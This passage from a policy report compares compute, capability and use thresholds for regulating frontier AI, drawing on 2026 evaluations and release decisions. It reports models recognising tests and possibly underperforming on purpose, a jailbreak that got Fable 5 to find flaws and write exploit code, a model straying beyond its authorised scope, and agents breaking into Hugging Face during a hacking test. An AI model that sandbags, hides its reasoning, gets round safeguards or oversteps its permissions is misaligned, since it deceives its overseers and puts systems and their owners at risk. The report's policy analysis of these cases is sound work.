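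METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. That may well be sound expert judgement, but METR didn't apply a pass mark, and a company challenging such a decision in court would have a lot to argue about.

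### Do high scores mean practical help?

In biology, the harm depends on how much more people can do with a model than without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues measured this in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either leading AI models and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76 people).

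For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models had no safety classifiers switched on. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the internet group would succeed. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

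The AI group did better in some other respects. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the tasks.

After the trial, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. This estimate deserves less weight than the planned comparison because the researchers chose the method after they knew how few people had succeeded.

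The same kinds of model outperform experts on written biology tests. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why their high scores did not lead to more help for participants. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. In one task, the models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

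Laboratory work also involves skills that are hard to explain in writing, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Some participants may have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to one. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

A regulator who relied on the written tests would probably have overestimated how much these models helped beginners. But the trial doesn't show that current models are safe. It began in June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. Models have improved a lot since then, and people have had more practice with them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. A trained biologist might also get more out of a model than these beginners did.

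The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper came out in February 2026. A developer that had to run a similar trial before each release would wait many months, and might have a better model by then. Laboratory trials are therefore more useful for checking how well cheaper tests predict how much a model actually helps people than for deciding individual releases.

There is a similar gap in software research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on their own at 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those taking four to eight hours. METR's strictest estimate for Sol, an older model, implies a 50% success rate on tasks of more than 11 hours. The tasks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data like these that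 benchmarks greatly overstate how well AI does real work. He thinks they favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark.

METR has started to use longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe its latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

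This criticism applies less to hacking. Attackers can usually tell at once whether an exploit works, much as they could on an automatically marked test. A benchmark could therefore overstate how useful a model is as a researcher and still be a fair guide to how well it attacks poorly defended systems.

### Models that recognise tests

AI models can detect signs of a test, such as an artificial setting or an unusually neat problem, and may behave differently as a result. They may behave better in a test of propensity (what a model tends to do) than they would in ordinary use. They may also do worse than they could in a test of dangerous capability, which would make them look safer than they are.

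METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often showed awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. This makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that Sol deliberately underperformed, though it does not show that it did. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a check for deliberate underperformance in an earlier model, GPT-5. METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that such underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading.

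Both checks depend on the developer. Its checklist answers have to be true, and the model's written reasoning has to reflect how the model reached its conclusions. METR praised OpenAI for not training its models to make their reasoning look acceptable, because such training could teach them to hide their intentions. METR says it may worry more if future models misbehave less visibly, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks an ordinary test before release can't settle whether they have, and that testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

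A "safe" result is less reliable when dangerous models underperform on the test. Suppose that ten of 100 models are dangerous and that the test never flags a harmless one. If it detects 90% of the dangerous models, 91 models get a safe result and one of them is dangerous. If underperformance or poor elicitation reduces the detection rate to 50%, 95 models get a safe result and five of them are dangerous. A safe result is then almost five times as likely to be wrong, but every flagged model is still dangerous.

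### Would safety margins and outside testers help?

Regulators can allow for errors by setting the threshold below the level they consider dangerous. In its first tests, AISI found that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. If the dangerous level were a full takeover of the network, Opus 4.6 would have reached a threshold set at an average of 16 steps. Regulators would have gained about two months' warning, but they would also have restricted a model that could not complete the attack.

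A margin wide enough to cover every error would restrict models long before they became dangerous. The highest estimate of Sol's time horizon is about 24 times the lowest. AISI calculates from METR's data that time horizons for software tasks, measured at 80% reliability, have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, a 24-fold margin would restrict models about 19 months before they reached the dangerous level. It would be better to agree on how to mark cheating first, and then add a smaller margin for the remaining uncertainty.

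Several testers are better than one if they make different mistakes. If three testers each have an independent 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%. If they all use the same poor harness or test the same outdated checkpoint, that chance could still be close to 20%. Each tester should therefore choose some of its own tasks and tools.

Testers also need enough time and access. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks and had access to the model for ten business days, half the time the EU's code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. METR did not set out to check whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

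OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about Sol that relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence, so more access would not resolve all the doubt.

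A law could guarantee testers access to the model for a minimum period and the freedom to publish their verdict, while still protecting trade secrets. Companies have taken some steps themselves. OpenAI has agreed to allow some form of embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company, according to *AI #197*, a December 2026 newsletter by the commentator Zvi.

### Treating "cannot rule out" as a positive result

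A regulator could also restrict a model whenever testers cannot rule out the dangerous ability, as some companies have done voluntarily. If a model could be released just because it failed a test for that ability, its developer would benefit from weak elicitation, meaning testing that doesn't bring out everything the model can do. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, the restriction would stay in place if elicitation were too weak to settle the question, so the developer would have a reason to help the testers do their work well.

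But nobody can prove that a model will never do something with better tools, so this rule could restrict every strong model indefinitely unless the law specifies how much evidence is enough. None of METR's estimates for Sol was robust, so a strict version of the rule would have restricted the model, while one that allowed expert judgement based on all the evidence would have permitted its release. The law could require, for example, that two independent teams fail to elicit the ability within a set budget, using the best available harness and a version of the model without safeguards.

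### Where a capability threshold could work

These measures make capability usable as a legal threshold for some harms. Cyberattacks are the best candidate, because testers can define success precisely and another team can repeat the test. A law could restrict any model that takes over a specified simulated network, provided the law also fixed the number of attempts, the token limit and the scoring rules. The threshold would have to account for the lack of defenders in current simulations, and testers would have to replace the network as developers learned to prepare for it.

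Failing a capability test should have less legal effect than passing one. A fail could permit the release of the version tested, with the tools tested, for a limited period. If someone later found a harness that made the model much more capable, the regulator could order a new test. That would work for a model on the company's own servers, but it would come too late for open weights, so their developer should have to meet a higher standard of proof before release.

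Capability in biology is harder to measure, because a realistic trial takes months and quicker written tests don't reliably predict practical help. A threshold based on written tests would need a wide safety margin, so it would restrict some models that give criminals little help. A fixed pass mark for the ability to automate AI research would be premature while METR's estimates for one model differ 24-fold and its staff have to judge much of the open-ended work themselves.

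## What happened when releases were limited on capability grounds?

Anthropic and OpenAI have had written capability thresholds since 2023 and Google DeepMind since 2024, so there is a record of how such thresholds work in practice. The clearest cases come from 2026 and concern hacking. In most cases, the company chose to limit the release. In one, the US government intervened and Anthropic withdrew a public model from all its users.

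### What the companies promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit levels. It sets a "High" and a "Critical" level for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model is High for cyberattacks if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

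OpenAI promises not to release a model rated High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified them. OpenAI's leaders decide the rating after an internal group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, so test scores don't settle it automatically.

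Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. They cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation and automated AI research. Lower "alert thresholds" give warning that a model may reach one of these levels before its next full assessment. Google DeepMind can still release a model that has reached one of the levels for misuse, provided it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It considers how well the safeguards work, who will have access and what other public models can already do.

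Anthropic used to make the strictest promise. Its first policy, from 2023, required safeguards for each capability level, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed the company to deploy or even store a model only if the model was well below the next threshold or had the required safeguards.

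Anthropic dropped that general promise on 24 February 2026. It now argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) therefore separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic now promises to delay only for models that could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that seem to have helped double the pace of AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures, it will delay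 until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the commercial pressure to release is greatest. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

The July policy also has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research.

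| Company | Cyber threshold | Consequence | How rivals' models count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical | Safeguards before release; at Critical, during development too | OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model with weaker ones, but must announce it and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level | Release only if the remaining risk is acceptable | One factor in judging the remaining risk |
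| Anthropic | None | No set limit for cyber | Can help justify a release; if the comparison plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve |

### Precautionary ratings at OpenAI

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as the company's first launch treated as High in cybersecurity, also as a precaution.

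OpenAI released both products with the safeguards that a High rating requires. It was in effect applying a "cannot rule out" rule, which was tolerable because a mistaken rating would not keep a useful product off the market. The biology rating may well have been mistaken. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, leading models from mid-2025 gave beginners no clear advantage in completing the core tasks. If ChatGPT agent was no better, its users put up with some unnecessary refusals, a minor problem compared with the harm OpenAI was trying to prevent.

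The benefit of the cyber safeguards was temporary. By June 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.2, which did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on the UK AISI's short hacking tasks. Restricting GPT-5.3-Codex could have delayed criminals' access to that level of skill on short tasks by about four months.

### Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic went further and gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected government and technology partners, so that organisations running critical infrastructure could find and repair flaws in their software. Anthropic argued at the time that the model was too dangerous to release broadly. *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the release.

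Epoch AI found that the model was well ahead of the trend at building exploits, which gives that argument some support. Defenders had access to it for about two months before Anthropic publicly released a successor with safeguards.

Anthropic's managers chose to hold the model back even though the company's policy had no cyber threshold requiring it. The decision was reasonable, and it came less than two months after the company had weakened its pledge to pause, so a company can act cautiously without a binding promise. But rivals and regulators could not have predicted from the policy when Anthropic would hold a model back for its hacking skills, and nobody could have held the company to doing so.

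After announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic also experimentally reduced the cyber abilities of Claude Opus 4.7, a less powerful model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* (2026). A developer benefits from this kind of work under a capability threshold, because a model that can no longer do the dangerous task falls below the threshold. The developer would gain nothing under a compute threshold, because removing a skill does not reduce the number of operations already used in training.

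### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used.

The most important of these were classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests or answers that look like harmful cyber work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so a user who got slightly past them would usually reach only harmless material. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get round the safeguards. None found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

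Researchers at Amazon found a narrower method, which got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. ITPro reports that Amazon told Anthropic first, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed the issue with US officials. He was reportedly concerned more about the most advanced models in general than about Anthropic's.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular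 frontier model.

Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some users also complained of censored answers to basic biology questions.

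#### The government's reasons

Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a way around the safeguards. When the government lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that it had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He mentioned American leadership in AI and agreement across the government, but not what Fable 5 could do that other models could not.

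The executive order of 2 June ruled out compulsory clearance under its own arrangements, but ten days later export-control law gave the government a veto.

President Trump had already ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, who could not tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic or reflected an extreme view of national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the directive by describing its products as if they were weapons.

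Without a published threshold, outsiders cannot easily tell a safety decision from a punishment. Anthropic itself says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear criteria and a fair process. An analyst at Constellation Research, in *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), saw the main lesson as the lack of a set process for approving models.

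#### Could other models do the same thing?

Anthropic's main defence was that Amazon's researchers had obtained nothing special. It reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also asked eight models to write the code that exploited the single flaw, and all eight succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model.

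If these results are right, Amazon's researchers did not show that the public could get Mythos-level hacking from Fable 5. But the results come from Anthropic, which wanted its product available again. Anthropic also reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. This is useful support, but it is second-hand, and the strength of the safeguards doesn't show whether the other eight models could do the same work.

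The comparison also doesn't address the risk that a method of getting past a safeguard might yield something trivial at first and something dangerous later. To rule this out, testers would have to try the method on tasks that only the strongest models can do. Anthropic says the method exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. An independent team could have checked that claim within days, and publishing the result would have done more to settle the dispute than the list of weaker models did.

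The new classifier may have changed little about what users can do. When it blocks Amazon's technique, Anthropic's system passes the request to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws and write the same exploit code. The classifier is therefore useful only if the technique could have been extended to tasks that Opus 4.8 can't do.

### What a consistent rule would have required

According to Anthropic's results, a government rule restricting any model that can write the exploit code in Amazon's report would have covered Fable 5 and the eight other models. The government could have restricted all nine or decided that the skill was too common to restrict. Restricting only Fable 5 and its sibling, Mythos 5, would have treated models with the same skill differently.

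A better rule would be based on everything the underlying model can do, including what its safeguards block. A hole in Fable 5's safeguards could in principle expose some of the strongest hacking skills available, while the same hole in Haiku 4.5 would expose only Haiku 4.5's weaker skills. This is the best argument for acting against Fable 5 first, and it could have justified a short suspension while testers worked out how much the technique unlocked. The same treatment would then have to apply to any company's model with comparable skills behind its safeguards, or a developer could avoid a suspension by having better relations with the government.

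The administration appeared to be moving towards more equal treatment. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that OpenAI had to give the government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July.

Restricting access by nationality was poorly suited to the danger, because once a way around a safeguard becomes known, people of any nationality can use it. Under the directive's terms, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while a British engineer at Anthropic who was repairing the safeguards could not. Export controls normally depend on nationality because they are meant to keep technology from foreign powers.

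Anthropic also warned that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would, if applied to everyone, stop nearly all new releases, because testers can find such a jailbreak in every company's safeguards. Any workable rule therefore has to distinguish serious jailbreaks from minor ones. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners, based on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models?
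- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack?
- How easily can someone learn the technique?

Amazon's finding would score low on the first question if Anthropic's tests are sound. It might score higher on effort, because Anthropic describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read code and fix any flaws.

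### The marginal test and its weakness

The question about existing tools is a marginal test, which compares the harm people could do if a company releases a model with the harm they could do anyway. If criminals can already get the same help from a free model, withholding another one protects nobody and deprives honest users of a good product. Google DeepMind applies this reasoning when it decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable.

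Each release changes the baseline for judging the next, so small increases can add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals carry out 1,000 successful cyberattacks a year, and that a regulator blocks any model that would raise the current figure by more than 10%. Ten companies in turn release models that each raise it by 5%. All ten models pass, and by the end there are about 1,630 attacks a year, an increase the regulator would have blocked if a single model had caused it.

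Developers could also exploit the test. A company whose new model would raise the figure by 30% could release it as three successive versions, each adding about 9%, or wait for a rival to release first and then point out that the danger already existed. Companies can also cite their own earlier releases. Five of the eight models that reproduced the exploit from Amazon's report were Anthropic's, although the other three would have been enough to make its point.

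OpenAI's framework partly limits this race downwards. If a rival releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own, but it must keep them stronger than the rival's, explain the change publicly, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards could still fall until they were only slightly better than the worst in the industry.

Another remedy is to fix the baseline at a particular date. OpenAI's High level in biology and chemistry depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons compares against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. In the invented example, a fixed baseline would show the whole increase from 1,000 to 1,630 attacks, but not whether blocking the eleventh model would prevent any of them. A decision about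 that model therefore still needs the marginal test.

The marginal test suits a company better than a government. Anthropic defines it as a comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic cannot avoid the risks from OpenAI's products. The US government could restrict both companies, so it should not treat the danger from one American model as fixed when it decides about another. It has less control over foreign models. If it had restricted every American model that could reproduce the exploit, people in other countries could still have used Kimi K2.7.

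### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was the next company to restrict a model because of its hacking skills. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on early tests and expert opinion, it could not rule out a Critical rating for a forthcoming model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended automated monitoring to all of the model's tool use.

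Whether this followed the framework is debatable. The framework calls for a halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards for the Critical level, but some Astra training and testing continued. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet confirmed the rating and that the continuing work met the new requirements. But OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged its own compliance. OpenAI had also said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, but its plan to do so came on 18 August, 11 days after the warning about Astra.

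That plan appeared in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release. OpenAI said it slowed down because of Astra's possible rating and a July incident in which OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Astra was not involved in that incident. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covered.

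On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model with Critical cyber capability in *Path to Astra* (2026), and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. A small group of testers gets the full cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI's arrangement was much the same as Anthropic's with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Astra was still available to the public under the highest rating in OpenAI's framework, but with limits on which functions people could use. A student could still ask it for help with chemistry homework or a spreadsheet. A ban on models above a certain amount of compute would have blocked those uses too. The arrangement's weakness is that it relies on refusals and filters to block access to the dangerous skill, and Amazon's researchers had shown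 in June that even very strong safeguards have gaps.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The problem was how the model tended to behave (its propensity) rather than its capability.

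The arrangement OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra protects against malicious users, but GPT-6.1 Astra could have caused harm even when its users meant well. For example, a company might ask an agent to repair one program, and the agent might also log in to a neighbouring system without permission because the repair is easier from there. Vetting the company's staff would not prevent this, since they asked for nothing wrong, and a filter for malicious requests might not either.

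A capability threshold doesn't measure this difference. If GPT-6.1 Astra were as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, a rule based only on hacking skill would have to treat the two alike. OpenAI had good reason to treat them differently, because one model's failure to follow its instructions changes what could go wrong even when the test scores are equal.

Capability still affects how much the behaviour matters. A weak agent that goes outside its instructions will usually fail at whatever it tries, while one that can break into well-protected systems might do serious damage before anyone notices. Anthropic says in its policy that when the risk of sabotage by an AI system first becomes plausible, a developer may be able to argue that the system is too limited to succeed. That argument would be hard to make for a model with Astra's hacking skills. The developer would need good evidence that the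 model stays within its instructions, or controls that stop it when it does not.

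## How can compute, capability and use be combined in one rule?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly restricted dangerous models under rules they had written and interpreted themselves. A law would have to specify which developers must test their models, which results lead to a restriction, and who can change the thresholds later. Legislators can choose from six main designs, and can combine them because each corrects a different mistake.

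| Design | Who decides | When | Evidence | Error it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line that regulators update | Regulator sets the line; developer does the arithmetic | Before training | Planned number of operations | Covering too many or too few models as technology changes |
| Definition relative to the best current models | Regulator | After testing, and again as rivals improve | Benchmark scores | Covering models that have fallen behind |
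| Separate threshold for each hazard | Regulator or approved testers | After training, before release | Tests of each dangerous ability | Both over- and under-inclusion, for the listed hazards |
| Developer's revenue or research spending | Legislature sets the figure | Every year | Company accounts | Burdening small developers |
| Rules on inference compute | Company that runs the model | During use | Customers' identities and how much computation they use | Missing abilities that appear only with heavy use |
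| Rules on use | Legislature lists the uses | When someone puts a system to a listed use | Purpose and setting | Missing weak systems that do harm, and burdening harmless uses of strong ones |

### Compute lines and definitions that move

The simplest way to keep a compute threshold up to date is to let a regulator change it. The European Commission already has this power, whereas California's SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment, as the Center for Data Innovation points out.

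A legislature could also tie the compute threshold to the largest known training run, so that it adjusts automatically. Suppose that run used 10^27 FLOP and the threshold were 1% of it, or 10^25. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's central forecast, the threshold will be 4.6 × 10^25 a year later. If efficiency also improves threefold in that year, a dangerous ability that used to take 10^25 FLOP will take only 3.3 × 10^24. The compute needed for that ability would fall from exactly the threshold to about one-fourteenth of it in one year.

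A definition based on the best models' capabilities, like the EU's, has a similar problem, because it stops covering models that rivals have overtaken, even if they are still dangerous.

According to Zvi, OpenAI has suggested another way to measure progress, using the perplexity of its base models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Unlike a compute total, it would capture gains from more efficient pre-training. But it would miss gains from reasoning training, which comes after the base model is trained, and like loss, it is a poor guide to any one dangerous skill.

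### A threshold for each hazard

Separate thresholds for each hazard let a regulator restrict only the capability that causes concern. If a model crosses the threshold for hacking but not the one for biology, its developer can limit hacking requests and leave the rest of the product alone. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals from June 2026, lists four hazards: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that automates AI research.

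Testing every model for every hazard would be expensive. If each test cost $250,000, four tests on 100 models would cost $100 million. A regulator can avoid much of this cost by choosing tests according to the type of model, even though type is a poor measure of danger. For example, a model that produces only DNA sequences doesn't need a hacking test.

The list of hazards will also be incomplete. If a model were very good at manipulating financial markets, a law that listed only Anthropic's four hazards might not cover it. The regulator therefore needs the power to add a hazard, after giving notice and explaining the evidence for the change.

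### The developer's size

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, that laws on frontier AI should focus on the companies that build it instead of on individual models. This approach suits duties that aren't specific to one model. For example, a company's protection against theft affects all its models, including those it never releases.

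A company's size is also easy to check in advance. The company knows roughly what it earned and spent last year, and an auditor can confirm the figures.

Anthropic proposes rules that would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. On Heim and Koessler's cost estimates, adjusted for cheaper chips, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $3.5 million in late 2026, so a company with a $1 billion research budget could pay for more than 280 of them. The compute condition would therefore exclude few leading developers. It would mainly exempt their smaller models, and large companies that build products on other developers' models.

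A size threshold can miss a dangerous model built by a small company. A revenue threshold can also be hard to apply. For example, if a software company adds an AI assistant to an existing product, it is unclear how much of the product's price counts as AI revenue.

### Inference compute and use

Rules on inference would apply to whoever runs a model, often a cloud provider. The provider might have to identify its heaviest users, keep records or cut off an account. Ansari rated 20 such measures himself and found that large providers already used the underlying technology for 15. A second person rated seven of the 20, agreed with him on five and was one step more cautious about the other two.

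The technology would not stop a determined opponent. Ansari found no measure adequate against a technically highly skilled state that runs the model itself. He also warns that fine-tuning a model can remove its built-in protections, although the provider's controls outside the model may still work.

A limit on computation would be easy to evade. Suppose a provider had to identify any customer who used more than 10^21 FLOP in a month. DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs about 10^19 FLOP to process 100 million tokens, the limit AISI set for one run of its simulated attack. The rule would apply to a customer who made more than 100 such runs, but also to a company that used the model to summarise millions of documents. An attacker who wanted 1,000 runs could divide them among 20 accounts and use only half the limit on each.

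Identifying heavy users is still worthwhile, because it gives investigators a record and puts little burden on honest customers. But it works only for models that run on servers the user doesn't control. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does.

Rules on use are better suited to harms that depend on the setting, such as discrimination in hiring. The Center for Data Innovation notes that states already have separate laws for these harms, including Colorado's statute on automated decisions. Rules on use do less against deliberate attacks, because a criminal who breaks into a company's network is already breaking the law, and another rule about what AI may be used for probably won't deter them.

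### Three models under each design

Three hypothetical models show how the designs differ. Model A is a general model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP by a company that earns $3 billion a year from AI. It is slightly behind the best current models and average at hacking. A startup with $20 million in revenue distilled Model B from a stronger model using 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Model B is very good at hacking. Model C is a genome model that a university laboratory trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

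| Rule | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line at 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| Compute line at 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| Must match the best current models | Not covered | Missed | Missed |
| Cyber benchmark | Not covered | Covered | Missed |
| 10^25 FLOP plus Anthropic's size conditions | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| Rules on inference | Covers use on a provider's servers | The same, but nothing if the startup publishes the weights | Little effect if researchers run it themselves |
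| Rules on use | Covers listed uses only | Covers listed uses only | Covers listed uses only |
| Filter at 10^24 FLOP, then tests for each hazard | Tested, and free to be released if it passes | Tested, with its hacking abilities restricted | Tested for biology only; the outcome depends on the result |

"Missed" in the table means nobody would check the model for the hazard it might pose. Model C may be harmless, but a regulator can't know that without looking at its training data and what it can do.

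Lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 makes no difference to any of these models. Only the cyber benchmark and the filter at 10^24 catch model B, the one known to be dangerous. The benchmark catches B only if somebody runs it, and a startup that wants to sell the model has little reason to do so unless required, as it is under the 10^24 filter.

On the same estimates as before, a training run at the 10^24 FLOP filter costs about $350,000, so a full evaluation at $1 million would cost almost three times as much as the training. Developers just above the filter should therefore start with a short test, and only those whose models do well at something dangerous should go on to a full one. AISI paid about $1.19 to run V4-Pro for 100 million tokens, so most of the expense of a short hacking test would be the testers' time, which a government could pay for.

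The filter would also become less effective over time. If efficiency improves threefold a year, another developer could match model B with less than 10^24 FLOP in about 18 months. At sixfold, it would take about 11 months. A second trigger for mandatory testing would help, such as being distilled from a model that is already restricted. New York's original bill had a clause on distilled models, but it applied only when the computing cost more than $5 million, and B's probably would cost less.

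If B came from a foreign company, a US law could stop American firms from hosting it but could not make the developer test it or withdraw published weights.

### The bills before Congress

The main proposals in the House of Representatives keep the 10^26 threshold. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, uses the same threshold as California, New York and Illinois, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, also uses it.

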